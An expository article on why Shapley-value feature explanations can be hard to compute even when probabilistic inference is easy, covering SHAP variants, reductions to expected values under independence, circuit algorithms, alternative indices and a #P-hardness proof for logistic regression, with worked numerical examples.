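# Why efficient probabilistic inference does not guarantee efficient explanation

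## Shapley explanations, tractable inference and proofs of hardness

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Probabilistic inference computes particular probabilities from such a model, for instance the chance that a patient has a disease given the results of two tests. A feature-attribution explanation gives each input feature a number that represents its share in a single prediction. A popular choice for these numbers is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members.

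Even when an algorithm can quickly compute any single conditional probability in a model, computing Shapley scores may still be slow, although each score is a weighted average of differences between conditional expected values. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that the scores can be NP-hard to compute (no polynomial-time method is expected) even for a predictor that returns the value of one feature, under a distribution whose marginal and conditional probabilities are all easy to compute. Other pairings of predictor and distribution do allow fast methods. Whether the scores can be computed efficiently depends on the predictor, the distribution and the exact definition of the score.

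### The Shapley score of a feature

Let N = {X₁, …, Xₙ} be a set of n features, each with finitely many possible values. A predictive function F, which can be a regression model or a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, maps each complete assignment of values to a real number. Evaluating F on one input takes polynomial time. A data distribution Pr gives each complete assignment a probability. The instance x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input whose prediction F(x) needs explaining. A coalition S ⊆ N is a set of features fixed at their values in x, and x_S denotes those values.

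A value function v assigns a number to each coalition. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and chose the expected output of F given that the features in S take the instance's values:

v(S) = E[F | x_S] = Σ_z F(z) · Pr(z | x_S),

where z runs over all complete assignments. Their reason was practical. Most models cannot accept an input with arbitrary entries missing, so an average over what the missing entries might have been stands in for the prediction. With no feature fixed, v(∅) is the plain mean E[F]; with every feature fixed, v(N) is F(x). Shapley scores with this value function go by the name conditional SHAP.

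The score of feature i averages the change in v when i joins a coalition:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

There is an equivalent form that many people find easier to remember. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as a procedure: put the features in a uniformly random order, add them one at a time, and credit each feature with the expected change at the moment it arrives. If B(π, i) denotes the set of features ahead of i in the order π, then

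φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_π ( v(B(π, i) ∪ {i}) − v(B(π, i)) ).

The weight in the subset formula is the fraction of orders in which the features ahead of i are exactly those in S. The features in S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so the weight is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) writes the same weight as 1/(n · C(n−1, k)) for a coalition of size k, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n−1. Each possible size, from 0 to n−1, therefore receives total weight 1/n, which the coalitions of that size share equally. With 30 features, a coalition of size 1 has weight 1/870, while a coalition of size 15 has a weight of about one in 2.3 billion. But there are 77,558,760 coalitions of size 15, so their total weight equals that of the 29 coalitions of size 1.

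The scores also satisfy the efficiency identity:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = F(x) − E[F].

In any single order, the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅), because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Averaging over orders preserves this total, so the scores also add up to v(N) − v(∅). The formula also makes the scores linear, meaning that the scores of a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sums of their scores. A constant function's scores are all zero, so adding a constant to F leaves its scores unchanged, and multiplying F by a constant multiplies every score by that constant.

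### A complete example: the AND of two features

Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ AND x₂, let the four inputs be equally likely, and take the instance (1, 1), where F = 1. Among the inputs that agree with the instance on S, v(S) is then the fraction on which F outputs 1. Only one of the four inputs satisfies the AND, so v(∅) = 1/4. Once x₁ = 1 is fixed, the output depends on x₂ alone, so v({1}) = 1/2. By symmetry v({2}) = 1/2, and v({1, 2}) = 1.

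With two features there are only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Change credited to x₁ | Change credited to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The scores sum to 3/4, which is F(x) − E[F] = 1 − 1/4.

Shapley scores depend on the distribution as well as the function. For the same AND function and instance, if x₁ equals 1 with probability 0.9, independently of x₂, the coalition values become 0.45, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the scores become 0.075 for x₁ and 0.475 for x₂. The score for x₁ is low because x₁ is almost always 1, so fixing it at 1 changes the expected output only slightly.

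### Two other value functions

The Shapley formula accepts any value function. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare conditional SHAP with two alternatives. Write (x_S; z) for the input that takes the features in S from the instance and all other features from z. Interventional SHAP uses

v(S) = E_{z∼Pr}[ F(x_S; z) ],

so that the missing features come from the data distribution regardless of the fixed ones. Baseline SHAP uses one fixed reference input r and no distribution at all:

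v(S) = F(x_S; r).

If the features are independent, fixing some of them leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so conditional and interventional SHAP give the same values, as they do in both versions of the AND example. In that example, baseline SHAP with r = (0, 0) has coalition values 0, 0, 0 and 1, and gives each feature a value of 1/2.

### What tractable inference means

A marginal query asks for the probability of a partial assignment, Pr(x_S), with the other variables summed out. A conditional query asks for the probability of one partial assignment given another. This is a ratio of two marginals: Pr(x_A | x_S) = Pr(x_A, x_S) / Pr(x_S). A model that allows fast computation of marginals therefore also allows fast computation of conditionals, as long as the condition has positive probability.

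*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) reduces all probabilistic reasoning to two operations, marginalization (the sum rule) and conditioning (the product rule), and warns that they are simple conceptually but not computationally. Summing out k binary variables by brute force means adding 2^k terms, and inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models. The exceptions have structure that an algorithm can exploit. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that represents a joint distribution. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Leland, 2025) states that computing marginals is #P-hard in general (as hard as counting solutions), but takes time linear in the size of the circuit if the circuit meets certain structural conditions.

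*Probabilistic Circuits*, by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, defines tractability for a class of queries on a family of models, although people often call a model tractable without specifying the queries. The class is tractable on the family if some algorithm computes the exact answer to every such query in time polynomial in the size of the model. A family can therefore be tractable for one class of queries and not for another. The paper's example is the Bayesian network, which represents a joint distribution as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each variable given its parents in a directed graph. Computing the probability of a complete assignment takes one multiplication per variable, but marginal queries are #P-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems of counting solutions.

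Shapley scores are another class of queries in this sense, and the definition does not imply that they are tractable whenever marginals are. For the predictor F(x) = x₁ with binary x₁, each coalition value is a single conditional probability, Pr(X₁ = 1 | x_S), so every coalition value is tractable if conditional queries are. The remaining step is to compute the weighted sum of these values. A more complex F adds further computation, because even one coalition value requires computing the mean of F under a conditioned distribution, which is the expected-value problem.

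### Distributions and predictors

The simplest distribution is the product distribution, also called fully factorized. All its features are independent, so Pr(x) is the product of n separate probabilities, and fixing some features does not affect the rest.

A naive Bayes distribution adds one variable X₀, the parent of all the others, which are independent given X₀: Pr(x) = Pr(x₀) · Pr(x₁ | x₀) ⋯ Pr(xₙ | x₀). To compute a marginal that does not fix the value of X₀, we multiply the relevant factors for each value of X₀ and add the results, which for a binary X₀ means adding two products of at most n + 1 factors each.

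In a Markov chain, the variables form a sequence and each depends only on its predecessor, so Pr(x) = Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) ⋯ Pr(xₙ | xₙ₋₁). A left-to-right sweep computes any marginal while storing only one number per value of the current variable.

In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state follows a Markov chain with a matrix of transition probabilities, and at each step it emits a visible symbol according to a second matrix. The probability of a sequence is a product of matrices, one per symbol, with a vector at each end. If a query leaves a position open, one sums the matrices of all possible symbols at that position.

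The empirical distribution of a dataset with m rows gives probability k/m to a row that occurs k times. Computing any conditional expectation takes one pass over the data, averaging F over the rows that agree with the instance on S. If no row agrees, Van den Broeck and colleagues set the expectation to 0. Marzouk and colleagues prove that hidden Markov models can represent empirical, Markov-chain and product distributions, provided the matrices may differ from one position to the next. For an empirical distribution, the hidden state can be the row number, which is chosen at the start and never changes.

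A decision tree tests one feature at each internal node and outputs the value at the leaf the input reaches. Every input follows exactly one path, so the mean output under a product distribution is the sum, over all leaves, of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it.

Deterministic decomposable circuits are a more general class of Boolean circuits, built from AND, OR and NOT gates under two restrictions. No input makes two branches of the same OR gate true (determinism), and the branches of an AND gate share no variables (decomposability). The formula x₁ OR x₂ breaks determinism, because (1, 1) makes both branches true. The equivalent x₁ OR ((NOT x₁) AND x₂) respects both restrictions. With uniform inputs, adding probabilities at its OR gate and multiplying them at its AND gate gives the correct probability of output 1, which is 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. Adding the branch probabilities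 of x₁ OR x₂ would wrongly give 1. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, note that these circuits include binary decision trees as a special case and can be exponentially smaller than any decision tree for the same function.

### NP, #P and reductions

A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" instance has a certificate of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment is the certificate. #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as computing how many satisfying assignments the formula has. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the answer is "yes" exactly when the count is above zero.

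Reductions compare the difficulty of problems. A polynomial-time reduction from A to B, also called a Turing or Cook reduction, is an algorithm for A that may call a subroutine for B and runs in polynomial time, counting each call as one step. The stricter many-one reduction translates each instance of A into one instance of B with the same answer, and it is the standard tool for NP. The lecture chapter *#P-completeness* explains that Turing reductions are more useful for counting problems because a large share of the proofs call the subroutine on several inputs, treat the answers as values of a polynomial, and solve for its coefficients.

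A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if every problem in #P does. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for that class. Hardness of either kind is conditional evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm, because nobody has proved that NP or #P contains a problem without a polynomial-time algorithm. A hardness proof shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would yield fast algorithms for the entire class, which few researchers believe is possible.

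Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give a reduction showing that counting can be hard even when detection is easy. Breadth-first search can detect a cycle in a directed graph in linear time. But a fast algorithm for counting simple cycles, those that visit no vertex twice, would also decide whether a graph with n vertices has a Hamiltonian cycle, one that passes through every vertex. That problem is NP-complete. The reduction replaces each edge with a chain of m two-way branchings, so that 2^m paths lead from one end to the other. A cycle of length ℓ becomes (2^m)^ℓ cycles. If the old graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the new one has at least (2^m)^n cycles. Otherwise the old graph has at most n^(n−1) simple cycles, all of length n−1 or less, and the new one has at most n^(n−1) · (2^m)^(n−1). This is below (2^m)^n if 2^m exceeds n^(n−1), and m = n log₂ n + 1 is large enough.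 The new graph has polynomial size, and its cycle count shows whether the old graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

For Shapley scores, Van den Broeck and colleagues distinguish computing the scores of all features, given F and the distribution, from deciding whether one feature's score exceeds a threshold t. Computing the score also solves the threshold problem, so a proof that the threshold problem is NP-hard shows that computing the scores is NP-hard too. Conversely, a fast method for the threshold problem could be used to approximate the score by bisection, since each answer halves the interval in which the score can lie. Both problems fix the instance at (1, 1, …, 1), without loss of generality, because one can rename the values of each feature.

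### Why an exponentially long formula does not prove hardness

With 30 features, the subset formula for one score has 2^29 terms, more than 536 million, and each further feature doubles the number. It is tempting to conclude that the scores must be intractable. But the length of a formula bounds only the cost of evaluating it term by term, and a different route to the same number may be short. The identity

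Σ_{S ⊆ {1,…,n}} Π_{i∈S} u_i = (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂) ⋯ (1 + uₙ)

has 2^n terms on the left and needs about n multiplications on the right. For n = 2 it is just 1 + u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ = (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂).

Shapley sums can simplify in similar ways. If the AND example is extended to n features, with uniform inputs and the all-ones instance, the features are interchangeable and so have equal scores. By the efficiency identity, the scores sum to 1 − 2^(−n). This gives each score without summing over coalitions: (1 − 2^(−n))/n, which for n = 2 is the 3/8 found above.

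A linear model F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with independent features is just as easy to explain, for another reason. When feature i joins a coalition, its term changes from w_i E[X_i] to w_i x_i and the other terms stay the same. The change is w_i(x_i − E[X_i]) for every coalition, so the Shapley score, which is an average of these changes, has the same value. Lundberg and Lee use this closed form, and they also treat the maximum of M numbers, where the inputs do interact. In a random order, a number can raise the running maximum only if no larger one has come before it. Their algorithm processes the numbers in sorted order and finds all the scores in time proportional to M² instead of M · 2^M.

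Formula length also fails to separate easy problems from hard ones elsewhere in mathematics. The standard example is the determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix. Both are sums of n! products, one for each way of picking n entries with exactly one in each row and column. The determinant attaches a plus or minus sign to each product, and the permanent omits the signs; for a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are ad − bc and ad + bc. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in about n³ steps, but Leslie Valiant proved in the 1970s that computing the permanent is #P-complete even if all entries are 0 or 1. His proof, as Arora and Barak present it, is a reduction that turns any Boolean formula into a matrix whose permanent gives the number of satisfying assignments. A hardness proof for Shapley scores needs a similar reduction that recovers the answer to a known hard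 problem from the scores of a suitable predictor and distribution.

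## Independent features, where cheap expected values give cheap explanations

Reductions can also prove that a problem is easy. If the features are independent, an algorithm can compute every Shapley score of a function F from a modest number of expected values of F. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, for every function F on discrete features, computing the conditional SHAP scores of F and computing E[F] reduce to each other in polynomial time under product distributions.

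Both problems use the same function, and the product distribution is part of the input, so an algorithm for the expected-value problem must handle every product distribution. Handling only the uniform distribution would not be enough, because the proof calls the algorithm with different probabilities each time.

Given all the scores, we can compute the expected value from the efficiency identity, E[F] = F(x) − (φ₁ + … + φₙ), with one evaluation of F and a subtraction. Computing the scores from expected values requires a way to handle the exponentially many coalitions.

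### From coalitions to a polynomial

Suppose for now that all features are binary and that the instance is x = (1, …, 1). Let F have n + 1 features X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ, with p_j = Pr(X_j = 1), and let X₀ be the feature to score.

The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so coalitions of equal size can share one term:

φ₀ = Σ_{k=0}^{n} [ k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! ] · D_k,

D_k = Σ_{|S|=k} ( E[F | x_{S∪{0}}] − E[F | x_S] ),

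where S ranges over subsets of {1, …, n}. It is now enough to find the n + 1 numbers D₀, …, Dₙ. Each of them is still a sum over as many as C(n, k) coalitions.

Next, we remove X₀ from the expectations. Let F₁ be the function F with X₀ set to 1, and F₀ the same function with X₀ set to 0. Both depend on X₁, …, Xₙ only. Because the features are independent, fixing those in S does not alter the chance that X₀ = 1, and fixing X₀ does not alter the distribution of the others. Hence

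E[F | x_{S∪{0}}] = E[F₁ | x_S],

E[F | x_S] = p₀ E[F₁ | x_S] + (1 − p₀) E[F₀ | x_S].

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − p₀)(E[F₁ | x_S] − E[F₀ | x_S]). For a function G of the n remaining features, let v_k(G) be the sum of E[G | x_S] over all coalitions S of size k. Then

D_k = (1 − p₀) · ( v_k(F₁) − v_k(F₀) ).

What remains is to compute v₀(G), …, vₙ(G) for a given G. The trick is to treat these n + 1 unknown numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial in a new variable z and to find a cheap way of evaluating that polynomial. For z > 0, define a new product distribution Pr_z by shifting every probability towards 1:

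Pr_z(X_j = 1) = (p_j + z) / (1 + z).

If E_z[G] denotes the expected value of G under Pr_z, then

v₀(G) + v₁(G) z + … + vₙ(G) zⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z[G].

Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, give a proof of this identity that is shorter than the original. Let y run over all assignments to the n features, and let δ_i(y) equal 1 if y_i agrees with the instance and 0 otherwise. Under independence, conditioning on x_S just replaces the factors of the features in S:

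E[G | x_S] = Σ_y G(y) · Π_{i∈S} δ_i(y) · Π_{i∉S} Pr(y_i).

Multiplying by z^|S|, summing over all S and exchanging the two sums gives

Σ_k v_k(G) z^k = Σ_y G(y) · Σ_S Π_{i∈S} z δ_i(y) · Π_{i∉S} Pr(y_i).

The inner sum has 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of choosing either z δ_i(y) or Pr(y_i) for every feature, so it is the expansion of the product Π_i ( z δ_i(y) + Pr(y_i) ). Each factor equals p_i + z if y_i = 1 and 1 − p_i if y_i = 0. In both cases this is (1 + z) · Pr_z(y_i), so the product is (1 + z)ⁿ Pr_z(y), and summing over y gives the right-hand side of the identity.

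We can also see the result without algebra. For each feature, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability t = z/(1 + z). We set the feature to 1 on heads and draw it from its own distribution on tails, so it equals 1 with probability t + (1 − t)p_j = (p_j + z)/(1 + z). The features whose coins land heads form a random coalition, which equals a given S with probability z^|S|/(1 + z)ⁿ. So E_z[G], a single expected value under a shifted distribution, is the average of all 2ⁿ coalition values E[G | x_S] with these probabilities as weights.

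The last step is to separate the coefficients. A polynomial of degree n is determined by its values at n + 1 distinct points, so we can compute E_z[G] at z = 1, 2, …, n + 1 and solve the resulting linear equations for v₀(G), …, vₙ(G). The system's matrix, with entries z^k, is a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible because the points are distinct. A subroutine for E[F] can also compute E[F₁] and E[F₀] if we set p₀ to 1 or 0. One score of a function with n + 1 features therefore takes 2(n + 1) expected values, plus the time to solve the equations, which Van den Broeck and colleagues put at O(n³).

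The proof uses independence twice, once to split off X₀ and once to write E[G | x_S] as a sum of products. The second use makes the exponential sum collapse. If the features depended on one another, the factor for a feature outside S would be its probability given x_S. Because that probability would change from coalition to coalition, the inner sum would no longer be the expansion of a product.

### The AND function again

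Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ AND x₂ with p₁ = p₂ = 1/2. Grouped by size, the coalition values found earlier give v₀ = 1/4, v₁ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and v₂ = 1, so the left side of the identity is 1/4 + z + z². On the right, each feature equals 1 with probability (1/2 + z)/(1 + z), and

(1 + z)² · [ (1/2 + z)/(1 + z) ]² = (1/2 + z)² = 1/4 + z + z².

To compute the score of x₁ by the method of the proof, we take x₁ as X₀. Then F₁ is x₂, and F₀ is zero everywhere. Only one feature remains, so two values of z are enough. At z = 1 the shifted mean of x₂ is 3/4, and multiplying by 1 + z = 2 gives 3/2. At z = 2 the mean is 5/6, and multiplying by 1 + z = 3 gives 5/2. The line through (1, 3/2) and (2, 5/2) is 1/2 + z, so v₀(F₁) = 1/2 and v₁(F₁) = 1. Multiplying these by 1 − p₀ = 1/2 gives D₀ = 1/4 and D₁ = 1/2. Both sizes have weight 1/2, so the score is 3/8, as before.

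Features with more than two values need little extra work. Van den Broeck and colleagues merge all of a feature's values other than the instance's value into one, and show that the resulting binary problem has the same scores. The derivation of Barceló and colleagues applies directly, however many values y_i can take. The shifted distribution mixes a feature's original distribution with a point mass at the instance's value.

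### Integrating instead of solving equations

The theorem assumes exact rational arithmetic. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a polynomial's coefficients are recovered from its values in floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors can grow exponentially with the degree, wherever on the real line the evaluation points lie. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports that the numerical error of Linear TreeShap, a fast interpolation-based algorithm for decision trees, was up to 10¹⁵ times that of a method that avoids the ill-conditioned Vandermonde matrix.

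The better method uses the fact that the Shapley weights are themselves integrals. For a function with n features,

k! (n − k − 1)! / n! = ∫₀¹ t^k (1 − t)^{n−k−1} dt.

The integrand is the probability that a particular coalition of size k forms when each of the other n − 1 features joins independently with probability t. Let h_i(t) be the expected change in the coalition value when feature i joins such a random coalition. Then φ_i is the integral of h_i(t) from 0 to 1. When the features are independent, h_i(t) is the difference between two expected values of F, by the coin argument above.

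Since h_i is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum of values at well-chosen points, computes its integral exactly with ⌈n/2⌉ points. It does so without recovering individual coefficients, and it needs about n expected values per score, while interpolation needs 2n. The points are usually irrational, though, so interpolation is still cleaner for a proof about exact rational arithmetic.

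For the AND of n features with uniform inputs, h_i(t) = (1 + t)^{n−1}/2ⁿ. Its integral is (1 − 2^{−n})/n, the same value that the efficiency identity gave earlier.

Mohammadi and colleagues apply quadrature to models that are weighted sums of products with one factor per feature. On a survival-analysis problem with 396,065 features, their exact version took about five minutes of GPU time per explanation. Allowing an error of 10⁻⁶ per score cut the mean time to 0.36 seconds. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that eight quadrature points reach machine precision even for very deep trees, and their code is now part of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles. Their method computes "path-dependent" scores, whose value function averages over the branches of a tree according to their shares of the training data. These scores differ in general from conditional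 SHAP scores.

### Which functions become easy to explain

The equivalence turns every known algorithm for expected values under independence into an algorithm for Shapley scores. Van den Broeck and colleagues list these classes of functions:

- *Linear regression.* The expected output is the output at the mean input, so one evaluation computes it.
- *Decision and regression trees*, through the sum over leaves described earlier.
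- *Additive tree ensembles*, including random forests and boosted trees. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. This argument needs an ensemble that adds or averages the outputs of its trees, and it does not cover one that returns their majority vote.
- *Factorization machines and regression circuits.* The former add interaction terms between features to a linear model, and the latter generalize linear regression to a graph.
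- *Deterministic decomposable circuits*, among them binary decision diagrams.
- *CNF formulas of bounded treewidth.* A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or their negations. Treewidth measures how far the graph of shared clauses is from being a tree. If it stays below a constant, a formula can be converted efficiently into a binary decision diagram.

Computing the expected value of a Boolean function under a product distribution is called weighted model counting, so decades of work on that problem apply directly. Logistic regression is not on the list because its expected value is hard to compute.

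The theorem does not depend on where F comes from, and it has been useful outside prediction. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues (2026) consider a table whose columns carry weights and ask how much each weight contributes to the order of the rows. The features are the weights, which vary independently, and F measures how much the ranking under other weights differs from the actual one. Because of the equivalence, they can study the expected difference instead of the Shapley sum.

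Suppose four records have the entries (20, 26), (30, 13), (40, 0) and (0, 39) and are ranked by weighted sum, highest first. Both weights are 1 but could equally well have been 2. We measure departure from this ranking by Kendall's tau, the number of pairs of records that swap their order. It is 0 if the two weights are equal and 3 if they differ, so its mean is 3/2, and each weight receives a score of 3/4.

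Kendall's tau is a sum over pairs, so computing its expected value requires only the probability, for each pair, that one record precedes the other. Standke and colleagues compute this probability in polynomial time for lexicographic orders and for rankings by the largest or smallest weighted entry. For rankings by weighted sum, their polynomial-time method requires integers written in unary, where a number's length equals its value. The problem is #P-hard when the numbers are written in binary. Computing the expected largest change in any record's position is #P-hard for all these rankings, and by the theorem so is computing the corresponding scores.

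### A direct algorithm for circuits

Arenas and colleagues independently reached the result for deterministic decomposable circuits. Their algorithm computes the coefficients v_k directly, gate by gate, without calling a subroutine for expected values.

Suppose a gate g depends on m variables. Each coalition of ℓ of these variables gives an expected output of g, conditional on the coalition having the instance's values. Let α_g^ℓ be the sum of these expected outputs over all coalitions of size ℓ. The algorithm stores the m + 1 numbers α_g^0, …, α_g^m at each gate and works upwards from the inputs. The rules are easiest to remember when these numbers are the coefficients of a polynomial, A_g(z) = Σ_ℓ α_g^ℓ z^ℓ. Let p_y be the probability that variable y equals 1, and let x_y ∈ {0, 1} be its value in the instance.

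| Gate | Rule for the coefficients | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant a | α⁰ = a | a |
| Variable y | α⁰ = p_y, α¹ = x_y | p_y + x_y z |
| NOT, input g′ with m variables | α^ℓ = C(m, ℓ) − α_{g′}^ℓ | (1 + z)^m − A_{g′}(z) |
| OR, inputs g₁ and g₂ | add coefficients of equal size | A_{g₁}(z) + A_{g₂}(z) |
| AND, inputs g₁ and g₂ | sum α_{g₁}^i α_{g₂}^j over i + j = ℓ | A_{g₁}(z) · A_{g₂}(z) |

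The OR rule relies on determinism, which makes the gate's output the sum of the two branch outputs. The AND rule relies on decomposability and feature independence, because the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values only if the two branches are independent.

The OR rule also requires both branches to contain the same variables. Otherwise the coefficients on the two sides cover different coalitions. A preprocessing step called smoothing fixes this by attaching a formula that is always true, such as x₂ OR (NOT x₂), to the branch that lacks x₂. Take the circuit x₁ OR ((NOT x₁) AND x₂), with uniform inputs and the instance (1, 1). The left branch has the polynomial 1/2 + z, and smoothing multiplies it by 1 + z. The right branch gives (1/2)(1/2 + z), because fixing x₁ at 1 makes NOT x₁ false, which removes its z term. The sum is 3/4 + 2z + z². This matches a direct calculation,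 since the function is true with probability 3/4 if nothing is fixed, and with certainty once either feature is fixed at 1.

To score a feature, the algorithm runs this computation twice, first with the feature set to 1 and then with it set to 0. It subtracts the second run's final coefficients from the first's, weights the differences by the Shapley weights, and adds them up. It then subtracts the feature's probability of being 1 from the feature's value in the instance, and multiplies the sum by the result to get the score.

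The worked example of Arenas and colleagues is a circuit that decides whether a conference accepts a paper. It accepts if the paper follows the guidelines and either contains a deep theoretical result or, failing that, offers both a new framework and nice applications. All four features are 1 with probability 1/2, and the paper in question has everything except the deep result. For the feature "new framework", the two final polynomials differ by (1/2 + z)³ = 1/8 + (3/4)z + (3/2)z² + z³. The Shapley weights for four features are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the score is

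(1/2) · (1/32 + 1/16 + 1/8 + 1/4) = 15/64.

Nice applications also score 15/64, following the guidelines scores 23/64, and the missing theoretical result scores −9/64. The total is 11/16. The circuit accepts this paper with probability 1 and a random paper with probability 5/16. The difference is also 11/16, so the efficiency identity holds.

Smoothing can enlarge the circuit by a factor of up to the number of features. An improved version of the algorithm skips smoothing and multiplies by binomial coefficients at OR gates instead. If each arithmetic operation counts as one step, this version takes time proportional to the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features. Arenas and colleagues also extend the method to features with any finite number of values. Dropping either determinism or decomposability makes computing the scores #P-hard, even for uniform inputs.

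### Other ways of weighting coalitions

The Shapley weights enter the interpolation proof only at the end, after the sums over coalitions of each size are known. Barceló and colleagues conclude that the reduction works for every index that gives all coalitions of size k the same weight q_k, whatever those weights are. With n features, 2n expected values are enough.

The best-known alternative to the Shapley value is the Banzhaf value, which gives all 2^{n−1} coalitions of the other features the same weight. This is equivalent to having each other feature join independently with probability 1/2, so by the coin argument the Banzhaf value is the difference between two expected values, one with feature i fixed and one with it random. For the AND of three features with uniform inputs, each of the other two features equals 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. The expected output is 9/16 with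 feature i fixed at 1 and 9/32 with it random, so the Banzhaf value is 9/32. Two expected values suffice for any index in which features join independently, even if their probabilities of joining differ. The Shapley value is not such an index, but the integral formula expresses it as the average over t of the indices in which every other feature joins with probability t.

Barceló and colleagues extend both results to interaction indices, which score a set of m features jointly. If the weights depend only on coalition size, (n − m + 1)(m + 1) expected values are enough. If features join the coalition independently, 2^m are enough, regardless of n.

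The opposite reduction, from expected values to index values, needs a new proof because only the Shapley value satisfies the efficiency identity in general. In the example, the three Banzhaf values sum to 27/32, while F(x) − E[F] is 28/32. Barceló and colleagues add up the index values of all features under the shifted distribution, for n different values of z. Each total gives a linear equation in c₀, …, cₙ, where c_ℓ is the sum of E[F | x_S] over all coalitions S of size ℓ. The value of cₙ = F(x) is known, and c₀ = E[F] is the value sought. The equations have a unique solution if the empty coalition's weight, q₀, is positive. The coefficient of E[F] in every equation is −n q₀, so E[F] drops out of the system when q₀ = 0.

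One index with q₀ = 0 shows that the equivalence can really fail. Put all the weight on the largest coalition, so that the score of feature i is the change when it joins all the others:

F(x) − Σ_y Pr(X_i = y) · F(x with X_i set to y).

Computing the index for a binary feature takes two evaluations of F, with all other features held fixed. The index is therefore easy to compute for every function that is easy to evaluate, including those whose expected value is #P-hard to compute. This reverses the usual gap between inference and explanation. However, the index does not account for how a feature behaves in any smaller coalition. Barceló and colleagues leave open exactly which indices are equivalent to expected values, since some others with q₀ = 0 may still be.

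## Logistic regression on uniform inputs, where a simple distribution is not enough

Logistic regression differs from linear regression by a single operation. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps every number into the interval from 0 to 1:

F(x) = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

Let the n features be independent fair coin flips. The probability of a partial assignment x_S is then 2^(−|S|), which is easy to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing E[F] is still #P-hard when F is the probability predicted by a logistic regression model, before it is converted to a yes-or-no label.

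### Number partitioning

The number partitioning problem is to decide whether natural numbers k₁, …, kₙ can be divided into two groups with equal sums. This is possible for 1, 1, 2 but not for 1, 1, 4. The problem is NP-complete, and counting the subsets that have the same sum as the remaining numbers is #P-hard. If the total is odd, the count is zero, so we can assume that the total is an even number 2c. An exact split is then a subset with sum c, and P is the number of exact splits. P is even because the complement of each exact split is another exact split. For 1, 1, 2 we have P = 2, because both {1, 1} and {2} count.

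The reduction turns the numbers into a logistic regression with weights

w₀ = −m(c + 1/2), w_i = m·k_i,

where m is a large scaling factor. An input x selects the subset S of numbers with x_i = 1, and the weighted sum equals m times (sum of S − c − 1/2). Since all the numbers are integers, this is at least m/2 if the sum of S exceeds c, and at most −m/2 if it does not. For large m, F is therefore nearly 1 in the first case and nearly 0 in the second.

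Each subset can be paired with its complement, and their two sums add up to 2c. If the sums differ, exactly one of them exceeds c, and the pair contributes about 1 to the total of F over all inputs. If the subset is an exact split, both sums equal c. The extra 1/2 in w₀ then keeps both below the threshold, so the pair contributes about 0.

| Numbers | Sums in the four pairs | Contributions for large m | Mean of F |
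|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 0 and 4, 1 and 3, 1 and 3, 2 and 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | about 3/8 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0 and 6, 1 and 5, 1 and 5, 2 and 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | about 1/2 |

In general there are 2^(n−1) pairs, of which P/2 are exact splits. The outputs therefore add up to about 2^(n−1) − P/2, and dividing by 2ⁿ gives

E[F] ≈ 1/2 − P/2^(n+1), or P ≈ 2ⁿ − 2^(n+1)·E[F].

For 1, 1, 2 the second formula gives 8 − 16 · 3/8 = 2, and for 1, 1, 4 it gives 8 − 16 · 1/2 = 0.

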